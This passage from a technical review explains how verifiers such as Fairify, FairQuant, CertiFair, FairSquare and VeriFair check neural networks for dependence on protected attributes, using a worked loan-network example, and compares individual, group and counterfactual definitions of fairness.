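TwoSafe splits the directions rather than the income range. Splitting e1 at zero gives one piece with incomes from 0 to 0.51 and another from 0.49 to 1, and the overlap ensures that every permitted pair is in at least one piece. If the tool instead cut the income range at 0.5 and checked each half separately, it would never compare incomes of 0.495 and 0.505.

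TwoSafe also handles confidence without the large softmax error of the 2024 method. A confidence above κ implies that the winning score leads every other score by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)), which is about 2.2 for κ = 0.9. The tool uses this condition. With more than two classes, the condition admits some inputs whose confidence is too low, so it can cause false alarms but not false proofs.

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on four networks with a two-hour limit per query. The table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which they obtained a proof for ε = 0.001. They did not test thresholds below 0.6.

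| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Asymmetric definition | Symmetric definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 4 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particle classifier from CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

TwoSafe needed about 1.4 seconds to prove asymmetric robustness for the activity network, the largest tested, at a threshold of 0.7, but nearly two hours for ACAS Xu. The activity network's developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which can make verification easier. The ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers in which errors can build up. The ACAS Xu proof covers only part of the input space, because three of the five inputs were confined to narrow ranges.

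At ε = 0.01, the activity network satisfied the symmetric definition for a threshold of 0.9, but at 0.6 TwoSafe found a pair of inputs that violates it. The same pair violates the asymmetric definition, although TwoSafe ran out of memory when checking that definition directly. At 0.7 and 0.8, TwoSafe did not determine whether the network satisfied either definition.

The 2024 tool could verify only the Law School network. It often reported false counterexamples on the CERN network because of its softmax error, and it ran out of memory on the activity network. The 2026 paper gives the softmax error as up to 0.40 for five classes, but the 2024 formula gives about 0.33.

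The two papers also give different sizes for the networks in the 2024 experiments. The 2026 paper reports up to 15 ReLU neurons, while the 2024 paper reports up to 50 neurons. The larger figure may include input and output neurons, which have no ReLU. TwoSafe's 500 ReLUs are at least ten times either figure.

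## How is a network checked for dependence on a protected attribute, and what has been found?

The loan network violates exact fairness. For example, an applicant with income 0.4 and debt 0.2 scores 0.4 when s = 0 and 0.2 when s = 1, so the network approves the applicant for one value of s and refuses them for the other. A verifier that finds this pair can report that the property fails and stop searching.

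Although the network is unfair overall, the lender may still want to know where it is fair. One such region is everyone with an income of at least 0.6 and a debt of at most 0.5. Both neurons are positive there whatever the value of s, so the score is x − 0.2s. The score is at least 0.6 when s = 0 and at least 0.4 when s = 1, so the network approves everyone in the region in both cases.

The lender can also ask how large the unfair part is. When s = 0, the network approves applicants with x ≥ 0.25 and d ≤ 2x − 0.25. When s = 1, the limit on debt is the same, but income must be at least 0.45. The protected attribute therefore settles the outcome for applicants with an income from 0.25 up to 0.45 and a debt of at most 2x − 0.25. The area of this region is:

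∫ (2x − 0.25) dx from x = 0.25 to x = 0.45

= (0.45² − 0.25 × 0.45) − (0.25² − 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.09 − 0 = 0.09

So exactly 9 per cent of all combinations of income and debt get a different decision when s changes. The share of real applicants affected may be different. For example, if they all earned more than 0.45, the attribute would never affect a real decision.

Fairness tools return a counterexample, a certified region or a percentage. They also have an "undecided" category, which means something different in almost every tool.

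### Splitting the inputs and shrinking the network

Libra, which Urban and colleagues published in 2020, divides the input space into regions and computes guaranteed limits on what the network can do in each. It reports regions where the decision may depend on the protected attribute, but not a concrete pair of people who show that it does. It checks a property called dependency fairness, which Kim and colleagues treat as the same thing as exact fairness. Khedr and Shoukry describe it as stricter, because the output must not depend on the attribute at all. According to Kim and colleagues, Libra takes several hours on a network with 20 hidden neurons, even on several processors.

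In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) wanted counterexamples as well as proofs. They used Z3, an SMT solver (a constraint solver that handles logic and arithmetic together), to search product networks for violations of exact fairness. With 30 hours per network, Z3 settled one of the 25 networks. Dividing the input space into boxes didn't help, because the solver still had to deal with every neuron in every box.

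Their tool, also called Fairify, therefore also removes neurons. It first cuts every feature with a wide range into pieces, combines the pieces into boxes, and computes interval bounds for each neuron in each box. In a small box, many neurons can never be positive. For example, if income is at most 0.2 and debt is at least 0.5, the inputs of both loan neurons are at most −0.1, even when s = 1. Both neurons always output zero, so the tool can delete them. The score is then zero for everyone in the box, and nobody gets a loan, whatever their value of s.

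If the bounds don't show whether a neuron can be simplified, Fairify runs the solver on that neuron alone, using only the bounds on the previous layer. When a neuron is always positive, the tool keeps it but makes it linear by removing its ReLU. These steps are sound because the smaller network gives the same outputs as the original for every input in the box.

The solver then gets 100 seconds for the box. If it doesn't finish, Fairify runs the network on 1,000 random inputs and looks for neurons that never become active. It deletes those whose recorded values are also small, and gives the solver another 100 seconds. The deleted neurons might still be active for other inputs, so a proof obtained this way covers only the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest that the developer could deploy the reduced network instead of the original.

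The 25 networks have 9 to 300 hidden neurons and come from the data science site Kaggle and earlier fairness research. Eight use the Bank Marketing data to predict whether a client will take out a term deposit, five use German Credit and twelve use Adult. The main results concern age for the Bank networks, sex for the German ones and race for the Adult ones.

In 30 minutes per network, Fairify found counterexamples in 19 networks, left six undecided and proved none fair. Biswas and Rajan say that the two people in one counterexample, both 89 years old and working 59 hours a week, differ only in race. When they gave the six undecided networks an hour each and used smaller boxes, Fairify found counterexamples in three of them.

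An "undecided" result here can mean that the tool had barely started. Fairify divided the Adult inputs into 16,000 boxes, so it would have had to settle about nine per second to prove a network fair in 30 minutes. For AC4, one of the undecided networks, it attempted eight boxes and settled none.

Whether Fairify can reach a verdict may depend more on the share of neurons it can remove than on the network's size. In BM4, a Bank network with 300 hidden neurons, sound pruning removed 91 per cent of the neurons on average, and Fairify found a counterexample. In AC11, an Adult network with 40 hidden neurons, it removed 11 per cent, and Fairify could not reach a verdict even after an hour.

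A developer can also check fairness only within a particular population, such as people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. Biswas and Rajan call this targeted fairness. They ran two rounds of these queries, and Fairify disproved fairness for 21 of the 25 networks in one round and 22 in the other. It proved none of them fair in either round.

### From yes or no to a percentage

Fairify finished checking all 201 boxes for two of the German networks. It found counterexamples in 195 boxes for GC3 and in only two for GC4. Both networks therefore fail the fairness check, although they are evidently very different. Counting boxes can also mislead, since a single pair of people is enough to make a box count as unfair even if the network is fair to everyone else in it.

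FairQuant, the tool of Kim and colleagues, measures how much of the input space is fair. For each box it computes the range of possible scores twice, once for each value of the protected attribute. It keeps the limits as linear formulas for as long as possible. There are three possible outcomes:

- If both ranges lie above the threshold, or both lie below it, the network is fair to everyone in the box.
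- If one range lies above the threshold and the other below it, the attribute changes the decision for everyone in the box.
- In all other cases, FairQuant cuts the box in two and tries again.

Loan applicants with an income from 0.3 to 0.4 and a debt of at most 0.2 score between 0.3 and 0.4 when s = 0 and between 0.1 and 0.2 when s = 1. These ranges are on opposite sides of the threshold of 0.25, so the network discriminates against all of these applicants. For incomes from 0.4 to 0.6, the ranges are 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.4. The second range contains the threshold, so the tool has to split the box. It chooses which feature to split by multiplying each feature's estimated effect on the score by the width of its range. Debt has no effect here, so the tool splits income at 0.5. The upper half is fair, and the lower half needs more splitting.

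If the features are continuous, FairQuant's test cannot fully certify any network that approves some people and refuses others, even a fair one. Suppose the lender deletes the term 0.2s, which makes the network exactly fair. A box with low debts and incomes on both sides of 0.25 still contains approvals and refusals, so neither range lies entirely on one side of the threshold. Splitting makes such boxes smaller but never eliminates them. A tool that tracks the difference between two copies of the network would settle this case in the first layer, where the copies already agree.

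After splitting a box 15 times, FairQuant tests up to ten people from it. If changing the protected attribute changes the decision for any of them, FairQuant stops splitting and leaves the whole box undecided. It does the same with any box still unresolved after 20 splits. An undecided box may therefore contain a counterexample that FairQuant has already found.

Kim and colleagues tested the 25 networks from the Fairify study and seven new ones trained on the COMPAS data. They found counterexamples in all 32.

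| Dataset | Attribute | Networks | Most hidden neurons | Certified fair | Refuted | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Age | 8 | 300 | 84–96% | 0% | 4–16% | 0.4–71 seconds |
| German | Age | 5 | 124 | 33–99.8% | 0% | 0.2–67% | 0.3–32 seconds |
| Adult | Gender | 12 | 200 | 19–91% | 0% | 9–81% | 0.9 seconds to 8 minutes |
| COMPAS | Race | 7 | 10,000 | 97–98% | 2–3% | 0% | 0.01–101 seconds |

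The zeros in the "refuted" column mean that FairQuant found no box in which the attribute changes everybody's decision, but some people may still suffer discrimination. For the Adult network AC5, it found 71,012 counterexamples, yet the refuted share is 0 per cent and the undecided share is 81 per cent. The certified shares are more informative because they are guaranteed lower limits on how much of the input space is fair. For GC3, Kim and colleagues certified 58 per cent of the input space as fair, compared with 3 per cent when they ran Fairify on the same network and attribute.

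The input space in the COMPAS tests was probably tiny, so the results are less of a breakthrough in network size than they appear. For all seven networks, dividing the number of counterexamples by the refuted share gives 625, which suggests that the features other than race had only 625 combinations. If so, running each network 1,250 times would have answered the question without a verifier. The Adult networks are a harder test because their input spaces are larger, and FairQuant left up to 81 per cent of the input space undecided on Adult networks with no more than 200 hidden neurons.

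All these percentages weight every combination of features equally, as in the loan example. Kim and colleagues note that the method could use a realistic population instead.

CertiFair, Khedr and Shoukry's tool, also reports percentages, but of groups that share the same categorical features. It passes the product network to PeregriNN, a complete verifier that combines the triangle relaxation with splitting. Given enough time, PeregriNN therefore certifies or refutes every group, and one counterexample refutes a group. The networks had two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons. After ordinary training, exact fairness held in 2 per cent of the groups for Adult, 15 per cent for German Credit, 34 per cent for Law School and 47 per cent for COMPAS. The Adult figure is much lower than FairQuant's, but the networks are different and FairQuant can count part of a group as fair.

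Khedr and Shoukry also used the tolerant definition to compare checks near the training data with checks of the whole input space. With a tolerance of 0.03 on the Adult data, they found no violation around any training example, but only 66 per cent of the groups were free of violations overall. A developer who checked only around the training examples would have wrongly concluded that this network was fair.

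### Twenty-five networks and no proof

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) presents a tool that searches for counterexamples by exploring the network's patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. The tool uses concolic testing, which combines concrete runs with symbolic formulas. It runs the network on one person's data and records, for each ReLU, the condition that made its input positive or negative. It then uses a solver to find an input that reverses one of these conditions, runs the network on that input, and repeats.

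For a loan applicant with income 0.4, debt 0.5 and s = 0, the second neuron's input is −0.1, so it outputs zero. The score is 0.3, which means approval. If only s may change, the neuron's input is −0.1 + 0.2s, which the solver can make positive by setting s = 1. The neuron then outputs 0.1 and the score drops to 0.2, so the tool has found a counterexample.

In this form, the tool starts from known people and changes only their protected attribute. Huang and colleagues used 1,500 starting points per network and found counterexamples in 23 of Fairify's 25 networks, including five of the six that Fairify had left undecided after 30 minutes. The comparison is not quite even, because some of the searches ran much longer, one for almost 17 hours.

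The search found nothing for GC4 after trying all 1,500 people, although Fairify had found counterexamples in two of that network's boxes.

PyFair, the second version of their tool, searches a product network, so it can also vary the other features and change several protected attributes at once. It found counterexamples in 15 of the 17 Adult and German networks. In principle it can also prove fairness, if it works through every path. Huang and colleagues tested this on five German networks that they had made fair by setting all the weights on the protected attribute to zero, so anyone can see that the networks are fair by looking at the weights. PyFair proved two of them fair and ran out of time on the other three after 30 minutes. One proof, for a network with nine hidden neurons, took 1,798 of the 1,800 seconds allowed.

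The studies together leave little doubt about the 25 networks:

| Tool and run | Networks | Counterexample found | Proved fair | Undecided | Meaning of "undecided" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairify, 30 minutes | 25 | 19 | 0 | 6 | No counterexample yet, and some boxes not proved |
| Fairify, with a further hour for the six | 25 | 22 | 0 | 3 | The same |
| Huang and colleagues, one person at a time | 25 | 23 | 0 | 2 | No counterexample among the people tried |
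| PyFair, product network | 17 | 15 | 0 | 2 | Search ended without a counterexample or a proof |
| FairQuant | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 | Applies to parts of the input space, not to whole networks |

*Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) still describes the 25 networks by the results of Fairify's original 30-minute run, although Kim and colleagues have found a counterexample in every one. The questions that remain open are narrower, such as whether GC5 depends on sex, although FairQuant found nine counterexamples for age in that network.

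These networks are unfair with respect to the attributes that FairQuant tested, so no sound verifier could have proved them fair. The lack of proofs is therefore not only due to weak tools. Athavale and colleagues showed that proofs are possible for trained networks, using their own small German Credit network.

### How many outcomes can one person get?

A counterexample compares two versions of a person, but there are many more versions when several attributes are protected, such as race, age and sex. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) therefore count how many different outcomes a network can give one person when only these attributes change.

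Each "outcome" is a band of the network's score rather than a decision. The score runs from 0 to 1, each band is 0.05 wide, and the count is the number of bands that a person's scores fall into as the protected attributes vary. The loan applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 scores 0.6 or 0.4 depending on s, which counts as two outcomes, although both lead to a loan. The highest possible count is 20, at which the protected attributes alone can move the same person from almost certain rejection to almost certain acceptance.

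HyFair first uses an integer program to look for a large difference between the scores of two copies of the network. From there it searches at random for people with higher counts. The most successful search method was simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. Each search ran for four hours.

Akash and colleagues tested the 12 Adult and eight Bank networks from the Fairify study. In six of the Adult networks, they found people with 20 outcomes, and in the other six the highest counts were between 16 and 19. In the Bank networks that they searched, the highest counts were between six and nine. Because the search is random, the true maximum may be higher in networks where the highest count found was below 20. People with the highest counts are rare. In the Adult network AC2, an average search found 2,245 people whose outcome depended on a protected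 attribute, and only about four of them had the maximum of 19 outcomes.

They left two Bank networks, BM4 and BM7, out of the search because they considered them certified fair. This can't be right, because their own results include counterexamples that Fairify found in both networks, and in BM7 some people had about five outcomes. Kim and colleagues also found more than 5,000 counterexamples in each. Most likely, the integer program reached its 100-second limit without finding a violation, in which case the correct verdict was "unknown".

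### What can be done after a "no"

The lender can repair the loan network by deleting the term 0.2s. Researchers have also tried keeping the attribute as an input and changing the training instead.

A common way to reduce this dependence is to collect counterexamples, give both versions of each person the same label, and train the network again with these cases added. Huang and colleagues examined three networks retrained this way. In random samples, the share of people whose decision depended on a protected attribute had fallen from 9.3 per cent to between 1.0 and 2.6 per cent, but PyFair still found counterexamples in all three networks.

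Akash and colleagues had mixed results with retraining. It lowered accuracy by at most 2 per cent but sometimes made the discrimination worse. In the Adult network AC8, the search found about 2,070 affected people before retraining and about 3,090 after, and the highest number of outcomes rose from 17 to 20.

They also tried leaving the network unchanged and adding rules that make the system refuse to answer in the worst regions. They found these rules by training a decision tree on people with high and low counts. In the Adult network AC12, this cut the number of affected people found from about 1,660 to seven, although at least one of the seven still had 19 outcomes. The network's accuracy doesn't change, but someone else has to decide about the people the system turns away.

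**Adding fairness to the training objective.** Khedr and Shoukry train with a penalty for unfairness. They compute an upper limit on how far the outputs of the two copies in the product network can differ, and the training tries to reduce this limit along with the errors. The results for exact fairness were:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Groups certified before | Groups certified after |
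|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 97.9% |
| German Credit | 75.3% | 72.7% | 14.8% | 92.6% |
| COMPAS | 68.3% | 65.1% | 47.2% | 100% |
| Law School | 87.6% | 84.9% | 34.2% | 70.1% |

Accuracy fell by between two and three and a half percentage points. A complete verifier confirmed these gains by checking the groups after training, but the penalty itself offers no useful guarantee. Khedr and Shoukry prove that a network is fair if the upper limit reaches zero. However, their formula for this limit covers all pairs of people, not only similar ones, so the limit can reach zero only if the network gives everyone the same output.

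A network can always become fairer by giving more people the same answer, so the share of positive decisions is also reported for each network. For Adult, this share fell only from 20.8 to 18.1 per cent. On German Credit, with the tolerant definition, a moderate penalty certified 95 per cent of groups, with 73 per cent accuracy, while a penalty five times as strong certified every group but lowered accuracy to 66 per cent.

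A score of 100 per cent under the tolerant definition is not necessarily desirable. Khedr and Shoukry reached it on Adult and COMPAS. If the numerical features can vary continuously, these two networks cannot use any of them, including age and working hours.

Zhang and Sun try to make verification after training unnecessary by starting with a fair network and keeping it fair during training. The initial network has random weights close to zero, and they use Fairify to prove that it is fair. The proof succeeded on all six datasets they tried and took between 2 and 38 minutes. Such a network is easy to prove fair because it has hardly learned anything. On Adult its accuracy was 75 per cent, about what it would get by giving everyone the majority answer.

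To keep the network fair while it learns, Zhang and Sun use randomised response, a technique that sometimes replaces a true value with a random one. At each step, the training uses a person's real protected attribute with a certain probability and another value otherwise. They choose the probability so that the attribute's effects on the weights cancel out on average. They prove that such an update can be expected to preserve fairness, and conclude that the trained network is guaranteed to be fair.

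The argument doesn't fully support that conclusion. It relies on averages and small steps, whereas actual training uses random samples, which can deviate from the average. The proof also starts by assuming that changing the attribute leaves the network's output exactly the same, but Fairify checks only that the decision is the same.

The loan network passes Fairify's check for incomes of at least 0.6 and debts of at most 0.5, since every applicant in this range gets a loan. Suppose training then raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5. This change treats both values of s identically, so it meets the conditions for a permitted update. But an applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 scores 0.6 when s = 0 and 0.4 when s = 1, and so now gets a loan only when s = 0.

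Zhang and Sun tested the trained networks by changing the protected attribute of each person in the test data, and no decision changed in any of nine combinations of dataset and attribute. Networks with ordinary training did much worse on some combinations. On the Law School data, only 26 per cent of their test decisions stayed the same when gender changed. These tests are good evidence that the method works for people like those in the data, but Zhang and Sun did not run a verifier on the trained networks, so the rest of the input space remains unchecked.

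Average accuracy fell slightly, from 80.8 to 80.2 per cent, and training on the Adult data took 2 per cent longer. COMPAS was the exception, with accuracy falling from 72.5 to 67.8 per cent.

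## Does a network that passes the fairness check treat people fairly?

The loan network would pass the exact fairness check trivially if the term 0.2s were removed. It would also pass if the lender kept the term but entered s = 0 for everybody. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) consider withholding the attribute in this way insufficient for fairness and sometimes harmful.

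For example, applicants without debt now have a score equal to their income, so the network approves those with an income of at least 0.25. If these applicants' incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1 when s = 0, but only from 0 to 0.5 when s = 1, the network approves 75 per cent of those with s = 0 and 50 per cent of those with s = 1, even though it never gives different decisions to two people who differ only in s.

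The lender can reply that income matters for repaying a loan. That defence is weaker for a feature that mainly acts as a proxy (a stand-in) for the protected attribute. Suppose the lender replaces s with a district code r, which is 1 where nearly all residents have s = 1, and 0 elsewhere. If training gives r the weight of 0.2 that s had, the network refuses debt-free applicants with an income of 0.4 when r = 1 but approves them when r = 0. It still passes the check for s. A check for r would reveal the problem, but the lender would have to think to run it.

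*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this discrimination based on redundant encoding. A well-known form is redlining, in which lenders deny services to certain neighbourhoods because of who lives there. The encoding may be hard to notice. For example, the paper cites an informal study that used the sexual orientation of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men.

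Withholding the attribute can also make a model less fair. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. If the insurer predicts accidents from car colour alone, it overcharges people of that race. Adding race to a linear model lets it correct for the part of the preference that is unrelated to aggression. The exact check would reject this corrected model because its predictions depend on race, but would pass the unfair one.

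### Choosing who counts as similar

Dwork and colleagues define similar treatment with a similarity metric d, which states how far apart any two people are for the purpose of the decision. The classifier may decide partly at random, so M(p) stands for the probabilities of the possible decisions about person p:

for all p and q: D(M(p), M(q)) ≤ d(p, q)

For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between the two approval probabilities. Randomized decisions avoid the decision-boundary problem that makes tolerant fairness unusable for continuous features, because the approval probability can rise gradually from 0 to 1.

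The result of the check depends largely on the choice of metric. If d is the difference in income, a lender can satisfy the condition by approving each debt-free applicant with a probability equal to their income. In the example population, the lender then approves 50 per cent of people with s = 0 and 25 per cent of people with s = 1. A different metric could compare people by their income rank within their own group. An income of 0.2 with s = 1 would then match an income of 0.4 with s = 0, and the condition would require the same approval probability for both.

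Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it should be public. They admit that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available is among the hardest parts of their approach. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds that choosing the metric could require sociologists, legal scholars and experts in the relevant field.

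### Equal rates and counterfactual people

Group fairness compares rates instead of individuals. Its simplest version, demographic parity, requires similar approval rates in both groups. A common test is the "80% rule", which Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, describe as a legal guideline for avoiding discrimination in hiring:

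P(approved | s = 1) / P(approved | s = 0) ≥ 0.8

The network without s fails this test, because 50 divided by 75 is about 0.67. Another version, equal opportunity, compares only qualified people, such as those who would repay.

These criteria can conflict. Suppose 80 per cent of applicants in one group and 40 per cent in another would repay a loan, and the lender approves 90 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not in both groups. The error rates are equal, but about 95 per cent of approved applicants repay in the first group and 75 per cent in the second. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the general result that several desirable criteria cannot all hold when the underlying rates differ.

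Equal rates can also hide bad treatment of individuals. A lender could approve everyone with s = 0 and an income of at least 0.25, but only the poorest 75 per cent of people with s = 1. The rates would match, but the lender would refuse the richest people with s = 1. Dwork and colleagues warn that a malicious company might deliberately choose the wrong members of a group to give the whole group a bad track record.

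Counterfactual fairness again concerns individuals, but it lets other features change along with the protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues require the decision about a person to be the same as it would have been if that person had belonged to a different group. Determining this takes a causal model of how the protected attribute influences the other features.

In the loan example, a causal model might assign each person a background value e between 0 and 1, and set income to e if s = 0 and e/2 if s = 1. For someone with s = 1 and an income of 0.2, the first step is to work out that e = 0.4. Changing s to 0 then gives a counterfactual income of 0.4. The network without s refuses the actual person but would approve the counterfactual one, so it is not counterfactually fair.

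Under this causal model, a lender could achieve counterfactual fairness by approving everyone with e of at least 0.25. That means an income threshold of 0.25 for s = 0 and 0.125 for s = 1, which violates the exact check. The table compares five rules for debt-free applicants:

| Minimum income, s = 0 | Minimum income, s = 1 | Approved, s = 0 | Approved, s = 1 | Exact check | 80% rule | Counterfactually fair |
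|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 (original network) | 75% | 10% | No | No | No |
| 0.25 | 0.25 (s removed) | 75% | 50% | Yes | No | No |
| 0.16 | 0.16 | 84% | 68% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 75% | 75% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kim and colleagues describe their exact check as a non-probabilistic form of counterfactual fairness. The check agrees with counterfactual fairness if the protected attribute influences none of the other features, but not in general. Counterfactual fairness relies on a causal model, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying this model is a strong assumption. A verifier cannot test that assumption by examining the network, because it concerns how people come to have their incomes.

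### Proving statements about rates

Demographic parity concerns how often a network approves people, which depends on how common each kind of applicant is. One applicant, or a pair of applicants, is therefore not enough to show that a network violates it. To check the property, a verifier needs a population model, which assigns probabilities to the possible inputs.

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents FairSquare, a tool that computes guaranteed limits on such probabilities. It uses a constraint solver to find boxes of inputs that all lead to the same outcome, then adds up the probabilities of the boxes. The total for approved people is a lower limit on the approval rate, and one minus the total for refused people is an upper limit. The search stops when the limits are tight enough to show whether the fairness condition holds.

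The loan network without s shows how few boxes this can take. Keep the same incomes, but let debts range evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups:

- Among people with s = 0, the network approves everyone with an income of at least 0.625, and everyone with an income from 0.25 to 0.625 and a debt of at most 0.25. These boxes contain 37.5 and about 9.4 per cent of the group, so the approval rate is at least 46.8 per cent.
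- Among people with s = 1, the network refuses everyone with an income below 0.25, and everyone with a higher income and a debt above 0.75. These boxes contain 50 and 12.5 per cent of the group, so the approval rate is at most 37.5 per cent.

The ratio of the rates is therefore at most about 0.8. Albarghouthi and colleagues required a ratio above 0.85 in their experiments, so four boxes would be enough to prove the network unfair by that standard. The actual rates are about 61 and 25 per cent.

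The FairSquare evaluation covered 13 programs that predict whether someone has a high income, including decision trees and very small neural networks. Each was paired with three population models, giving 39 problems. FairSquare settled 32 of them, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair. None of the decision trees used sex as an input, but in the most detailed population model, three of the four ordinary trees were still unfair to women because other features were correlated with sex.

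One decision tree was modified to reverse 15 per cent of its low-salary decisions about women. This made it fair in all three population models and lowered its accuracy from 79 to 76 per cent. But the modified tree uses sex directly, so it would fail the exact check.

Boetius and colleagues add up boxes in the same way, but they find the boxes with the bound propagation and input splitting of ordinary verifiers instead of a constraint solver. Their tool took less than a minute on problems that FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes. Its bounds on the probabilities are guaranteed, given the population model.

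VeriFair, Bastani and colleagues' tool, samples people from the population model, runs the classifier on them and estimates the two rates. It keeps sampling until the probability of a wrong answer is below a chosen limit, such as one in ten billion. For the debt-free loan applicants, a standard statistical bound shows that about 4,000 people from each group are enough to establish with that confidence that the ratio is below 0.8.

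Sampling works for fairness because a few unusual people barely change a rate. A single unusual input can violate robustness, so Bastani and colleagues say their method does not apply to it.

Because VeriFair only needs to run the classifier, it can handle much larger networks. Bastani and colleagues tested it on networks with about 16 million parameters, including one that recognises sketches of dogs. They checked whether this network recognised dogs drawn outside the United States at least 85 per cent as often as dogs drawn by Americans. VeriFair took about ten minutes to find that it did not, as the actual ratio was about 0.59. The check takes longer when the required ratio is closer to the actual one. VeriFair took 84 hours when the required ratio was 0.60, and had no answer after 96 hours when it was 0.59.

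All these tools prove something about the population model, which may differ from the real population. In the simplest model that Albarghouthi and colleagues used, all features were independent. As they expected, every program that FairSquare reached a verdict on was fair in that model, because no other feature could act as a proxy for sex. A company that chose its own population model could therefore choose one that guaranteed a pass. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) suggests that a government agency could publish a model, based for example on census data, that companies would have to use.

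### Counterexamples who may not exist

The exact check can also seem too strict. Verifiers usually let each feature vary independently within its range, so a counterexample might be a 17-year-old with a doctorate and 30 years of work experience. Changing only the protected attribute can also create impossible people. If a form records both sex and whether someone is a husband or a wife, changing only the sex of a husband produces a woman listed as a husband. Other counterexamples are possible but so rare that the lender may never receive an application from such a person.

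The user can exclude impossible combinations by adding conditions to the property. If no applicant can have more debt than income, adding `(assert (<= X[1] X[0]))` to the VNN-LIB file is enough. The original loan network still fails, because the applicant with income 0.4 and debt 0.2 meets the new condition. Tools for group fairness can use such conditions too. One of the population models for FairSquare includes an inequality between two features, and Boetius and colleagues can restrict their probabilities to people who satisfy linear conditions.

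People who are possible but unlikely are harder to describe. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports on a method for excluding outliers from counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change in their data would have altered a decision. The method's search conditions include a model that recognises unusual inputs. A fairness verifier could include such a model too, but if few members of a minority appear in the data, the model may classify them as outliers and remove the people whom the check is meant to protect.

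A percentage can show how much a counterexample matters if the percentage reflects real people. In the original loan network, s changes the decision for 9 per cent of all combinations of income and debt. Among the debt-free applicants in the example population, it changes the decision for 20 per cent of people with s = 0 and 40 per cent of people with s = 1. Albarghouthi and colleagues propose a version of individual fairness that requires similar people to get the same decision with high probability. This version tolerates rare violations, including any that affect only a very small group.

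Nearly matching pairs do occur. *FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) cites a couple who shared all their bank accounts and assets but received different limits on Apple's credit card in 2019, which led to accusations of gender bias.

### What the narrow check is good for

The exact check needs no similarity metric, causal model or population model. If the network fails, the user gets a specific pair of people to examine. Even an unrealistic pair proves that the network uses the attribute directly, which may be reason enough to investigate.

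This roughly matches the legal idea of direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in the United States. Stoyanovich's course on responsible data science, *DS-GA 3001.009*, defines it as illegally treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, and lists the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as the relevant law for lending. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, concerns rules that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage, so it is closer to group fairness. The match is loose, because someone who deliberately uses a proxy may be discriminating directly, and a lender may be able to justify unequal rates. Stoyanovich's slides also relay a warning against equating statistical parity with legal or ethical concepts.

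Mohammadi and colleagues' method can guarantee exact fairness without retraining. For each applicant, it considers every possible value of the protected attributes and returns the majority decision, approving the applicant in a tie. For the original loan network, it approves anyone whom the network would approve with at least one value of s. The result is the same as removing s, so the approval rates for debt-free applicants are again 75 and 50 per cent.

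An applicant usually cannot run any of these checks, because the lender keeps the network secret. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographically prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The lender first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the network's weights without disclosing them, so it cannot secretly use different networks for different customers. Each applicant then receives a decision, a fairness certificate and a proof that the lender computed the certificate correctly from the committed network.

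The certificate is the distance the applicant's other features could move before the decision might change, whatever the value of the protected attribute. FairProof fixes each value of the attribute in turn, finds a lower limit on the distance to the nearest decision boundary, and takes the smallest result. For the loan applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4, the straight-line distances are about 0.25 with s = 0 and 0.15 with s = 1, so the certificate can be at most 0.15. On the German Credit data, producing a certificate and its proof took 1.17 minutes on average, and the file was 43.5 kilobytes.

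Besides finding the smallest distance, the check must confirm that the decisions for the different values of s agree. An applicant with income 0.3 and debt 0.1 is 0.05 from the boundary with s = 0 and 0.15 from it with s = 1, but gets the loan only with s = 0. FairProof's main algorithm listing has no separate step for this comparison. A small certificate does not prove discrimination. For example, in the network without s, a debt-free applicant with an income of 0.26 can get a certificate of at most 0.01 because the income is close to the threshold.

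## Can a verifier's answer be wrong?

A verifier's answer can be wrong because its program contains a bug, because it models the network with exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds, or because its method doesn't guarantee correct answers.

If a verifier wrongly answers that a property fails, the error is easy to catch, because anyone can run the network on the reported counterexample. An answer that the property holds comes with no input to test. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) links this difference to the NP-completeness of verification. If every such answer had a similarly short proof, one whose length grew only polynomially with the size of the query, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, and nobody knows whether they are.

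### Bugs and hidden counterexamples

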